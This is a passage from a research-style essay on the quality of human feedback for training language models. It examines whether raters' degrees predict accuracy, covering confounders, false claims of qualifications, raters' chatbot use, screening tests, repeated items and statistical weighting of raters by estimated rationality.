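Requests for medical advice often have no right answer, unlike a factual question about tendons. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria from physicians. In total, 262 physicians in 60 countries contributed to the benchmark. Phan and colleagues cite HealthBench as evidence that physicians often disagree on complex health topics.

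*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreement among three psychiatrists, all with medical degrees and between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. The psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes.

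The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 for how well a response explained the limits of an AI system to 0.295 for active listening. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Over all eight qualities it was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. The number of psychiatrists needed to raise a single-rater reliability of r to a target R is

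n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

The researchers count an average reliability of 0.75 as excellent. Reaching it would require nine psychiatrists to rate each response for the eight qualities together, and 32 for explaining limits.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists held different but defensible views of good care. In interviews, the first prioritized avoiding harm, the second cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. On explaining limits, the third psychiatrist gave a high score only when the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that the first had scored 4.

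The difference in strictness would affect comparisons here, unlike in the politeness ratings. If a developer picked two responses at random, the third psychiatrist would have given both a 2 about 85% of the time, and so would have expressed no preference.

The researchers also report a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, of −0.203 for this quality, and take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high the others scored low. That doesn't follow. Alpha is

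α = 1 − (disagreement within items / disagreement expected by chance).

A negative alpha can come from a steady difference in strictness. If one person gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, their scores for the same response would always differ by two points, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only half the time. With squared differences, alpha would be about 1 − 4/2 = −1, although neither person had ranked any response above another. The intraclass correlation for this quality was slightly positive, which fits that explanation better.

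Some of the disagreement may also come from the scale. A score of 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires the response to state the model's role clearly. A response that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice would have helped and worry that it would only produce conformity, but a clearer scale might have resolved some of the disagreement.

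Their account of the third psychiatrist as consistently strict is also questionable. They took average scores of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales to mean that this psychiatrist saw the most harm, but 5 on their published scales means no foreseeable harm. The scores therefore imply that the psychiatrist saw the least harm, unless the psychiatrist used the scales backwards.

The psychiatrists disagreed most where errors could be most serious. Their scores differed from the group mean by an average of 0.602 points on responses that might reinforce hallucinations and 0.598 on those that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. This shows that people with the same medical qualification and several years of practice can still apply different standards. It doesn't show that psychiatrists agree less than anyone else, because the study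 had no other raters. No one rated a response twice, so the psychiatrists' self-consistency is also unknown.

### Where a degree in the field helps

A degree in the field is most informative when specialists can establish the right answer but outsiders can neither look it up nor tell from the output which response is wrong. A step in a proof or an unusual drug interaction could meet these conditions. Even an advanced history degree would add little to someone's judgment of either. A relevant degree helps only if the rater also has time to check, since a pharmacist with three minutes may rely on the same surface cues as everyone else.

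For some items, other evidence of knowledge is more useful than a degree. An engineer's record of working software is a better sign that they can judge code than a diploma from ten years ago, and a native speaker of Vietnamese can judge Vietnamese prose without having studied it. If a program can check whether an answer is right, the developer may need people mainly to write good tests.

Judging how a chatbot should speak to someone in distress requires clinical knowledge, because a rater without it might not recognise advice that makes a delusion worse. But once a response has no clinical error, the score depends on each psychiatrist's own standards, so two psychiatrists can score it differently. The developer therefore has to choose a standard and write it into the instructions, since a medical degree does not determine which one a rater will apply.

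## What else differs between raters with and without degrees

If a developer's raters with degrees judge answers correctly more often than its other raters, university teaching might be the reason. But the graduates might also have been better readers before they enrolled, or the developer might pay them more and train them for longer. Prior reading ability, pay and training are possible confounders, which are factors linked to both education and feedback quality that can produce an association between them. Confounders can exaggerate or hide the benefit of a degree.

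### What raters bring with them

Universities select students who are already more able, so comparing raters with and without degrees probably exaggerates the benefit of a degree. The studies of school reforms could separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, but the rating datasets cannot. Differences in family income probably exaggerate the benefit too, because richer families can pay for books, tutoring and years without a wage. A rater's own income is a poor substitute for family income, because adjusting for it can hide part of the effect of schooling, as it may have done in the Dutch experiment.

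Age can flatter degrees too. In the POPQUORN reading task, people in their early fifties scored well above those aged 18 to 25, many of whom are too young to have finished a degree. An analyst who ignored age would credit some of that difference to education. (Pei and Jurgens did adjust for it.)

Differences in first language can hide an advantage of having a degree. A platform that recruits worldwide attracts graduates who read English as a second language, and they may miss a change of tone that a native speaker who left school at 18 would catch. Familiarity with tests can exaggerate the advantage. Graduates have had years of practice at multiple-choice questions, which could raise their scores on a screening test without helping them choose the clearer of two emails.

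### Pay, motivation and platform

Employers also add confounders. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, describes an American with a doctorate who applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that data work in Brazil pays less than $2 an hour on average. These are different kinds of work, but anyone who pooled ratings from both would be comparing people who differ in pay, country and language as well as schooling.

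Higher pay attracts more applicants and gives raters a reason to stay, though it may not make them care about the result. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues contrast crowd workers, who rate mainly for money, with researchers who label data for their own model. An unmotivated rater may choose the same option every time, regardless of the outputs.

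Some raters don't try to pick the best output. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor who had rated outputs for several companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A degree could raise or lower a rater's motivation, since a graduate might take the work more seriously or resent it as a stopgap.

Conditions can also change during a project. bianet reports that one client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the workforce. If a client dropped its degree requirement during an expansion like this, most of its raters without degrees would have worked only under the tighter limits.

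The recruitment platform can matter more than any of the education gaps measured so far. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the same entry requirements. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as having probably used a chatbot, based on what participants copied and pasted and whether they admitted using one. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also shared closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were not independent people.

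The same data show how easily a difference between platforms can be mistaken for a difference between groups of raters. Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. But the percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while only 8 of the 153 others did. The low score may therefore reflect careless clicking on Mechanical Turk, whether or not the raters used a chatbot.

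### Trained staff and outside raters at Baichuan

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared "highly educated" internal staff, who had completed several rounds of training in rating, with outside raters hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses from a model built by the Chinese company Baichuan AI, and could pick either response or call a tie. The staff's training could explain the result, so it isn't clear evidence in favour of degrees.

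The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. About 85% of the disagreements (25.5/30) were about whether a difference was large enough to count. Training sessions are a good place to set a rule for when to call a tie, which people don't learn at university.

The researchers then had GPT-4 judge 85 examples, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the internal staff on 64% and the outside raters on 44%.

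The choice of examples inflates this gap. Where the two groups agree, GPT-4 must match both or neither, so the gap comes entirely from the disagreements. Twenty points out of 85 examples is 17 examples. If these 85 included all of the 63 or so disagreements among the original 209 pairs, the gap across the full set would be only about 8 points (17/209). Chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out, because a gap of 17 examples would appear up to about 7% of the time even if GPT-4 leaned towards neither group.

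Even a reliable gap between the groups would not isolate the effect of education, because they also differed in training and employment. The internal staff probably knew what the company wanted and had more to lose from careless work. Yan and colleagues give no figures for either group's education, so some of the outside raters may have had degrees too. To separate these explanations, they would have needed trained raters without degrees and untrained raters with degrees.

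Agreement with GPT-4 is also a flawed measure of reliability, because GPT-4's verdicts can be wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human ratings, and the internal staff may have agreed with it because their instructions resembled those given to OpenAI's raters. A rater who secretly used GPT-4 for every verdict would have matched it most closely, though there is no evidence that anyone did. Some of the prompts involved mathematics and logic, so the researchers could have checked at least those responses against correct answers.

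In the main text of the paper, Yan and colleagues call the internal staff "domain experts" and compare the staff's agreement with outside raters (70%) to the staff's agreement with AI (64%), as if AI were the worse rater. The data don't support that conclusion, because the 70% covers all 209 pairs, while the 64% comes from examples chosen for disagreement. On those examples, the outside raters probably matched the staff much less than 70% of the time.

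Researchers and freelancers also differ in several ways at once. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which the researchers who ran it agreed with freelancers from Scale AI on 38% of judgments in one task and 46% in another. The researchers also knew the project better and cared more about the outcome. They agreed with one another on only 60% of a small sample, so their judgments were an uncertain standard for judging the freelancers.

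### Predicting accuracy without causing it

Having a degree can be a useful predictor of a rater's reliability even if something else explains the difference. Suppose a developer has 1,000 raters, half of them with degrees. Raters trained for the task are right 85% of the time and the rest are right 70% of the time, whatever their education. If most of the trained raters have degrees, raters with degrees will be right more often on average.

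| | Trained (85% accurate) | Untrained (70% accurate) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 400 | 100 | 82% |
| No degree | 100 | 400 | 73% |

The degree holders are 9 points more accurate, although a degree makes no difference among trained raters or among untrained ones. The degree predicts accuracy here because degree holders are more likely to have had the training. Keeping only the degree holders would raise average accuracy from 77.5% to 82%. Training everyone instead would raise it to 85%, and the degree would no longer predict accuracy.

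The prediction can also fail in a new pool of raters. Suppose a second developer thinks people without degrees need more help, and trains 70% of them but only 30% of its graduates. Its graduates would average 74.5% and its other raters 80.5%, so a degree requirement would make its data worse. A change of pay, platform or country can have the same effect if it changes who applies from each group or their working conditions.

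A platform's admission rules can hide a real advantage of having a degree. Suppose 30% of graduate applicants and 15% of other applicants judge well. The platform admits every graduate, but admits other applicants only if they pass a perfect test of judgment. All of its raters without degrees will judge well, compared with 30% of its graduates. Someone who studied only the platform's raters could conclude that degrees make people worse judges, even though graduate applicants were twice as likely as others to judge well.

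### Degrees that raters only claim to have

Researchers usually rely on raters to report their own education. Raters have little reason to lie when nothing depends on the answer, but a degree requirement gives them one. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of participants misstated characteristics such as their demographics to meet eligibility criteria. They warn that impostors can make up a large share of responses when researchers look for people with a rare trait.

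Impostors can outnumber genuine candidates even if most people are honest. If a share p of the pool qualifies and a share l of the others lie, the share of impostors among those who get in is

(1 − p)l / (p + (1 − p)l).

The table uses invented values of p and assumes that 10% of unqualified people lie.

| Requirement | Share who qualify | Impostors among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any degree | 60% | 6% |
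| Master's degree or higher | 15% | 36% |
| Doctorate in chemistry | 0.1% | 99% |

A 10% rate of lying is plausible. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes a University of Pennsylvania experiment in which 10% to 23% of participants in a paid survey misled researchers about their eligibility. According to Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, offering payment increased lying, but the amount made no difference. If that holds for raters, a developer can't prevent false claims by paying less, so it would need to check the degrees.

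Some suppliers may not have checked whether raters had the degrees that clients required. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports on an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. A former manager told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but "there were no verification checks". Internal documents described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Scale AI disputed the report and claimed it had clear safeguards to remove such work before customers received it.

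False claims of a degree make degrees look less useful than they are. If a fifth of the raters who claim a degree don't have one, and they rate as well as people who truthfully say they have none, a true gap of 9 points will appear as 7.2. The measured gap will be smaller still if people who lie about having a degree also rate carelessly. Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk character misrepresentation*, found that people who falsely claim to qualify can go on to give very different answers from people who really do.

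Genuine degrees also vary between countries. A bachelor's degree usually takes three years in England and four in the United States. A degree reflects much stronger selection where one young person in ten graduates than where half do. The gap between raters with and without degrees may therefore differ in size between American and Brazilian raters.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater's education matters less if they have a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts in June 2023, and trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It flagged 46% of the workers' 46 summaries as ChatGPT's, or 33% when the researchers required near certainty. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

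The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a second experiment with 720 people, they reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9% by asking participants not to use it and showing the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy.

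More recent evidence is mixed. The 8% that Xu and Malkin flagged on Prolific in 2025 is much lower than the 2023 estimates, but they used a different task and detection method. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-generated ones. Of those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so less experienced researchers may be missing some cases.

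Professional raters also use AI. Cox reports that companies supplying OpenAI have dismissed contractors for using it. According to an internal document, detection software is unreliable, so reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Speed may be a poor clue, because the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although chance could explain the difference.

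AI use may vary with education, which makes it a possible confounder. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which college-educated people were among the groups more likely to admit using AI to help write their answers. Suppose 40% of graduates and 30% of other raters pass their work to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, while people working alone are right 70% of the time. The graduates would be 2 percentage points more accurate even though their own judgment was no better. They would also agree with one another more often, because two people who ask the same chatbot will usually get the same verdict.

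Age also complicates the comparison. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that the probability of AI use fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of age, or about 7 points over 40 years.

All of these estimates come from written answers. Choosing between two outputs takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot. But a choice leaves no text to examine, so a developer would find chatbot use harder to notice.

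### A study that would isolate education

Researchers can't assign degrees at random, so they would have to make everything else as similar as possible. They could recruit from one platform in one country, offer everyone the same pay and time limits, and confirm each degree with the university that awarded it. They would also record age, first language and parents' education. Every rater would judge the same pairs of outputs, all with known answers, and judge some of them again later. The researchers could then measure accuracy and self-consistency without using another model or a group of staff as the standard.

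Researchers can assign training at random, though not degrees. If they trained half of each education group, they could test whether a degree still predicted accuracy once raters knew the rules. But showing that training removes a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 1,600 people in each education group, four times as many as detecting the gap, because researchers must compare two gaps, each measured on half the sample.

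Each rater would also take a separate ability test. The accuracy gap between raters with and without degrees would show what a recruiter learns from a degree alone. Adjusting that gap for test scores would show what a degree adds to the test, but a short, noisy test would make the adjusted gap misleading. Suppose a degree has no effect of its own, ability correlates at 0.5 with having a degree and at 0.4 with accuracy, and 40% of the variation in test scores is noise. After adjusting for the scores, degrees and accuracy would still correlate at about 0.09, and in a large study this would look like an effect of education. If only 10% of the variation were noise, the correlation would fall to about 0.02.

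Researchers would do better to record copying and pasting than to block it. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people they had asked and 4 of the 50 they hadn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

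The researchers should then repeat the study at a different pay rate and in another country. If the gap between graduates and other raters changed, a developer would have to measure it again in each new pool before relying on degrees there.

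## Selecting by degree compared with testing raters directly

If a developer has to measure the gap between graduates and other raters again in every new pool, it could test each rater directly instead. Testing costs more than reading a CV, so the choice depends on how much each method improves the group of raters the developer hires.

### What a weak predictor gains

Suppose a third of applicants hold degrees, and holding a degree correlates with reliability at 0.15. Both numbers are illustrative. A developer that hires only degree holders then raises average reliability, in standard deviations, by

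r × √((1 − p)/p) = 0.15 × √2 = 0.21,

where r is the correlation and p is the share of applicants with degrees. Applicants without degrees average 0.11 below the whole pool (0.15 × √½), so the gap between the groups is 0.32. Within each group, reliability varies almost as much as in the whole pool (√(1 − 0.15²) = 0.99). If it follows a bell curve in both groups, the chance that a random degree holder is more reliable than a random applicant without a degree is

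Φ(0.32/(0.99 × √2)) = 59%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The POPQUORN reading task implied similar figures.

Now suppose the developer gives every applicant a work-sample test that correlates with reliability at 0.5, also an illustrative figure, and hires the top third. The gain is

r × φ(z)/p = 0.5 × 0.364/0.333 = 0.55.

In this formula, p is the share hired, z is the cut-off (0.43 standard deviations above the average score) and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Hiring by test score gains more than two and a half times as much as requiring a degree, for the same number of hires. The gain would still be slightly larger than from requiring a degree if the test correlated with reliability at only 0.2.

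Once the developer has the test scores, knowing who has a degree adds almost nothing. If degrees and test scores correlate at 0.2, the best combination of the two correlates with reliability at

√((0.5² + 0.15² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.2²)) = 0.503.

Requiring a degree before the test can lead a developer to hire worse raters. With 900 applicants for 100 places, a developer that tests everyone and hires the top ninth gains 0.85. One that tests only the 300 degree holders and hires the top third of them gains 0.74, because it misses the best applicants without degrees. Testing only degree holders saves 600 tests, or $60 per hire at $10 a test, which might matter if raters work for a week but not if they work for a year.

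### How well tests predict work

A short test can reach a correlation of 0.5 if its items come from the job itself. Suppose raters' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The score on a test of n items then correlates with true accuracy at

√(0.01/(0.01 + 0.20/n)),

where 0.01 is the variance of true accuracy and 0.20 is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Seven items give a correlation of 0.51 and twenty give 0.71. If raters differ less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer needs about 28 items to reach 0.5.

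A real test probably predicts the quality of a rater's work less well than an ideal test would, because applicants may try harder on the test than in the fourth hour of paid work, and the work may gradually become less like the test items. Psychologists who study hiring have compared test scores with later job performance for decades, but they still disagree about how strong the relationship is.

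Much of the disagreement concerns range restriction, which *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* describes as a smaller spread of scores in the group studied than in the population of interest. Employers can rate the performance only of people they hired, whose test scores tend to be similar. In the example above, the correlation between test scores and reliability would fall from 0.5 among all applicants to about 0.29 among the top third. A developer that looked only at its own raters might wrongly conclude that the test was hardly worth giving. If it had hired only degree holders, it could not calculate a correlation between having a degree and reliability.

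Test scores vary less among employees than among applicants, so researchers correct for this by estimating how much scores vary among all applicants. If scores vary half as much among employees, the correction roughly doubles the measured correlation between scores and job performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* objects that few studies report the figures needed, so researchers have to extrapolate from other studies.

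*Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* reviews a kind of test close to a work sample, in which applicants write how they would handle a situation. The projected benefit of using such a test depends on how much the measured correlations are corrected upward. According to the review, Sackett and colleagues recommend raising them by at most 30%, while their critics favour 30% to more than 70%. The review projects that the test would improve an intake of 179 people by 18 candidates with the raw correlation, 23 with a 30% correction and 30 with a 70% correction.

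The same uncertainty applies to the 0.5 assumed for raters. If it were 0.3, the gain from testing would be 0.33 standard deviations instead of 0.55, which is still more than the gain from requiring a degree.

### Three ordinary raters or one better one

A developer can also leave its hiring alone and collect more judgments of each item. If three raters are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

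p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, which is better than a single rater who is right 73% of the time. The table combines majority voting with the two ways of selecting raters, again assuming an average accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Raters drawn from | One rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
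| All applicants | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| Degree holders | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| Top third on the test | 75.5% | 84.9% |

Three judgments per item cost three times as much as one, and the developer could instead use the same money to cover three times as many items with one judgment each. Using three ordinary raters compares better with hiring an expert. On Mercor's figures, an expert costs about three and a half times as much as an average AI trainer, so one expert would have to be right more than 78.4% of the time to justify replacing three ordinary raters.

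Shared errors reduce the benefit. Suppose that on a share s of the items all three raters follow the same habit, such as choosing the longer output, and therefore give the same answer. If that answer is right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy is

0.7s + 0.784(1 − s).

When s is 0.3, the majority of the three raters is right 75.9% of the time. When s is about 0.64, the majority is right 73% of the time, the same as the single rater, and when s is 1, the extra judgments do not improve accuracy at all.

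A degree requirement could increase s if people with similar schooling make similar mistakes. In the table, the requirement raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 81.0%. If it also raised s from zero to 0.3, that improvement would disappear. None of the rating studies measured whether degree holders share more of their errors.

### Items with known answers

The most direct test of raters' accuracy uses items whose answers the developer has independently checked. The developer mixes these items with ordinary work so that raters can't easily spot them, scores each rater, and retrains or drops those who fall below a cut-off.

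Short tests misclassify many people. Suppose the developer requires 15 correct answers out of 20. A rater who is right 80% of the time would fail about one time in five, and a rater who is right 60% of the time would pass about one time in eight. With 60 items and a cut-off of 45, about 1% of the weaker raters would pass, but about 13% of the better ones would fail.

Very easy items show only whether a rater is paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two model responses were, and some pairs were identical. Anyone who calls identical texts different probably isn't reading them. But raters also scored similarity of form and of meaning separately, and they agreed much less on meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33) than on form (0.61). Identical pairs don't test how well a rater can make the harder judgment about meaning.

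Raters also shouldn't be able to score well on the test by using a shortcut. Anna, the rater in the earlier example who always picks the longer output, would get a perfect score if the correct output were always longer, but 50% if the developer made the shorter output correct in half the items.

Testing raters against known answers can also reward conformity. When the "answer" is what the developer's researchers preferred, as in part of OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, the test measures agreement with the researchers. If they are wrong on 10% of the items, a perfect rater scores 90%, while a rater who makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100% and would be hired first. Questions of taste or values may have no correct answer, in which case the test can measure only agreement.

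### Repeated items

A developer can test a rater's self-consistency without knowing the correct answers. The developer shows the rater a pair of outputs, waits long enough for the rater to forget the choice, and shows the pair again in the opposite order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* used both the delay and the reversal. Reversing the order matters because someone who always chooses the left-hand output would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

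Repeated items should be few enough that raters don't notice them. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) gave graders student programs in batches and limited the number of repeats for this reason. The researchers chose programs of typical size with grades near the average, then measured how far apart each grader's two grades were.

A few repeated items give only a rough estimate of a rater's self-consistency. If the true rate is 85%, an estimate from 20 repeated pairs has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is useful, but they don't say how many a developer needs.

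Repeating items is a good way to detect random answers. In *PriorProof* (2026), four people compared formal mathematical proofs, and twelve of the pairs appeared three times each. A rater choosing at random would give the same answer all three times for about three of the twelve pairs. Three of the raters were this consistent on 11, 11 and 9 pairs, and the fourth on only 4. Random choices would produce 4 or more consistent pairs about 35% of the time, but 9 or more only about once in 2,500. The fourth rater also spent a median of about seven seconds on comparisons designed to take 90 to 120 seconds.

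The researchers acknowledge that they devised this screen after calculating their results with all four raters. The evidence against the fourth rater is strong, but a developer should fix its screening rule in advance so that it can't choose whichever rule gives the result it wants. Language models judging the same proofs were consistent on 9 to 11 pairs, so a consistency test might not catch a rater who pastes every comparison into a chatbot.

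A consistency test also can't detect that a rater consistently misunderstands a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer also wanted emotional support. This rater may give the same answer every time and earn a high score. Asking raters to explain a few of their choices could reveal the problem.

A low score can be equally misleading, because consistency depends on the items. Under the choice formula from the first section, a careful rater with β = 3 will repeat the first choice 54% of the time on a pair with a reward gap of 0.2. A much noisier rater with β = 0.5 will do so 61% of the time on a pair with a gap of 2. Developers should therefore compare raters on the same repeated items.

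Some items give nobody a reason to prefer either output. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent answers persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and cite survey research in which even sophisticated people lacked stable opinions on questions they had never considered. Developers should remove such items or let raters say they have no preference. Choosing a better-educated rater may not help, especially since traits such as education did not predict inconsistency in PluriHarms.

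### Estimating a rater's β

Known answers and repeated items each give a percentage. Researchers can also estimate β, the rationality coefficient, from how often a rater picks the better output. Rearranging the choice formula gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β × (r_A − r_B),

where P is the probability of picking the better output, A. Suppose two raters judge the same pair many times, and one picks A 90% of the time while the other does so 60% of the time. The left-hand side is 2.20 for the first rater and 0.41 for the second, so the first rater's β is 5.4 times as large.

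The choices determine that ratio but not the two values. If the gap in reward is 1, the values are 2.20 and 0.41. If the gap is 2, they are half as large. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that unless the gap is known, β can be recovered only up to this unknown scale. Estimates for different raters can still be compared if the raters judged the same pair.

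The paper tested the method on two simulated raters with β values of 0.01 and 1, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1. It reports a mean squared error of 0.061, which it describes as accurate. The square root of that is about 0.25, a quarter of the distance between the two raters. An error of this size is small enough to tell a careful rater from a nearly random one, but probably too large to rank two people of similar quality.

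Real people also remember their answers, so a developer can't show one pair to the same rater fifty times. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) suggests a calibration stage in which people follow a reward that the researchers have chosen. For language, a developer might award one point for each fact a summary contains, subtract one for each mistake, and ask raters to pick the higher-scoring summary. Because the developer knows the score gap in each pair, they can find the β that best fits a rater's choices. That β shows how well the rater applies this rule, which may differ from how well they judge tone or evidence.

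Ghosal and colleagues found in simulated navigation tasks that overestimating a rater's β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two outputs that differ by 2 in reward. The formula gives this mistake a probability of 27% if β is 0.5, but only 0.25% if β is 3. A system that assumes β = 3 therefore treats the mistake as strong evidence that the worse output is really better. A developer who assigned a high β to every graduate would be misled most by the careless ones.

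The method also assumes that raters want the same thing, as Freedman and colleagues state explicitly. If raters want different things, the estimate of β measures conformity to the majority. Freedman and colleagues warn that these estimates could vary with education, seniority or cultural background, so a system that relied on them might ask some groups for feedback too rarely.

### When a less rational rater is more informative

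A high β isn't always best, even when everyone shares the same preferences. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Papers on applications have a relevance of 8, those on benchmarks 5 and those on theory 1. The first conference has 80% applications papers and 20% theory papers, for an average relevance of 6.6. The second has 20% applications papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6, so the system should recommend the first.

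If application papers had a relevance of only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice. The system therefore has to learn how much better application papers are than benchmark papers. A professor with a β of 50 prefers the application paper almost every time in both cases, so the professor's choices don't reveal the size of the gap.

A less rational professor's choices do reveal the size of the gap. With β = 1, a professor would choose the application paper about 95 times in 100 if the gap was 3, but only 73 times in 100 if it was 1. The system could usually tell the two cases apart after about 20 comparisons.

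*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) had described this effect in general. The table shows how much one choice reveals about the size of a gap when the true gap is 1 and the system already knows β. The last column is β²P(1 − P), the standard statistical measure of information in this model.

| β | Share of choices for the better output | Information about the gap |
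|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |
| 50 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The most informative rater in this example picks the better output 92% of the time, so the result doesn't favour people who are close to guessing. In their own example, Freedman and colleagues describe a professor with a β of 0.01 as sometimes more informative than one with a β of 50. That is true in principle, but the professor with a β of 0.01 would choose the application paper 50.7% of the time at a gap of 3 and 50.2% at a gap of 1. Telling these two rates apart reliably would take nearly 80,000 comparisons.

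The benefit also depends on how much the system has already learned about the preferences. Barnett and colleagues show that a high β is better when the system has no information about which option is preferable. Lower values become useful once it has a fairly certain estimate of the order and needs to learn the size of the difference. They simulated 21 raters with β values from 0 to 4 who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. A system that chose the most informative rater for each question began with high-β raters and moved towards lower-β ones. It learned the preferences more accurately than a system that always asked the most rational rater, the one with the highest β.

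The simulation relies on conditions that a developer can't take for granted. The system was given every rater's β in advance, and the raters had no systematic biases. They also made fewer mistakes as the gap between the outputs widened, which is the only reason their mistakes were informative. A real rater might choose correctly when attentive but click at random on a fifth of the items. This rater would pick the better output 90% of the time whether the gap was small or large, so the mistakes couldn't be used to estimate its size.

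It is also simpler to ask raters how much better one output is than another, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The result is therefore a reason to keep some raters below the highest β, but not to seek out careless ones.

### Weighting raters and single judgments

Instead of dropping weaker raters, a developer can give their judgments less weight. One way is to put each rater's β into the formula for training the reward model, which then minimises

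−log σ(β(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))).

When the reward model scores two outputs equally, each choice moves the scores in proportion to the rater's β, so a choice by a rater with β = 3 has six times the effect of one by a rater with β = 0.5.

The weights are reliable only if the standard used to measure raters' accuracy is reliable. Suppose six of ten raters always pick the longer output, the other four always pick the correct one, and the longer output is correct half the time. The majority then always picks the longer output, so a developer that measured accuracy by agreement with the majority would score the six at 100% and the four at 50%. Under the weight used earlier, ln(p/(1 − p)), the four accurate raters would get a weight of zero. Testing the raters on a few items with independently checked answers would reveal the mistake.

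One weight per person is also crude, because someone may judge code well and medical advice badly. Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which β varies with the type of prompt or depends on facts about the rater, such as background. A developer could include education among those facts and estimate from the data how much it matters. They also describe a 2026 method that chooses the question and the rater together, so that each question goes to someone likely to judge that type well.

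Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every comparison. A language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the human's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the Linda problem, choosing "bank teller and feminist" would get a low β, while choosing "bank teller" would get a high one. The person's education plays no part.

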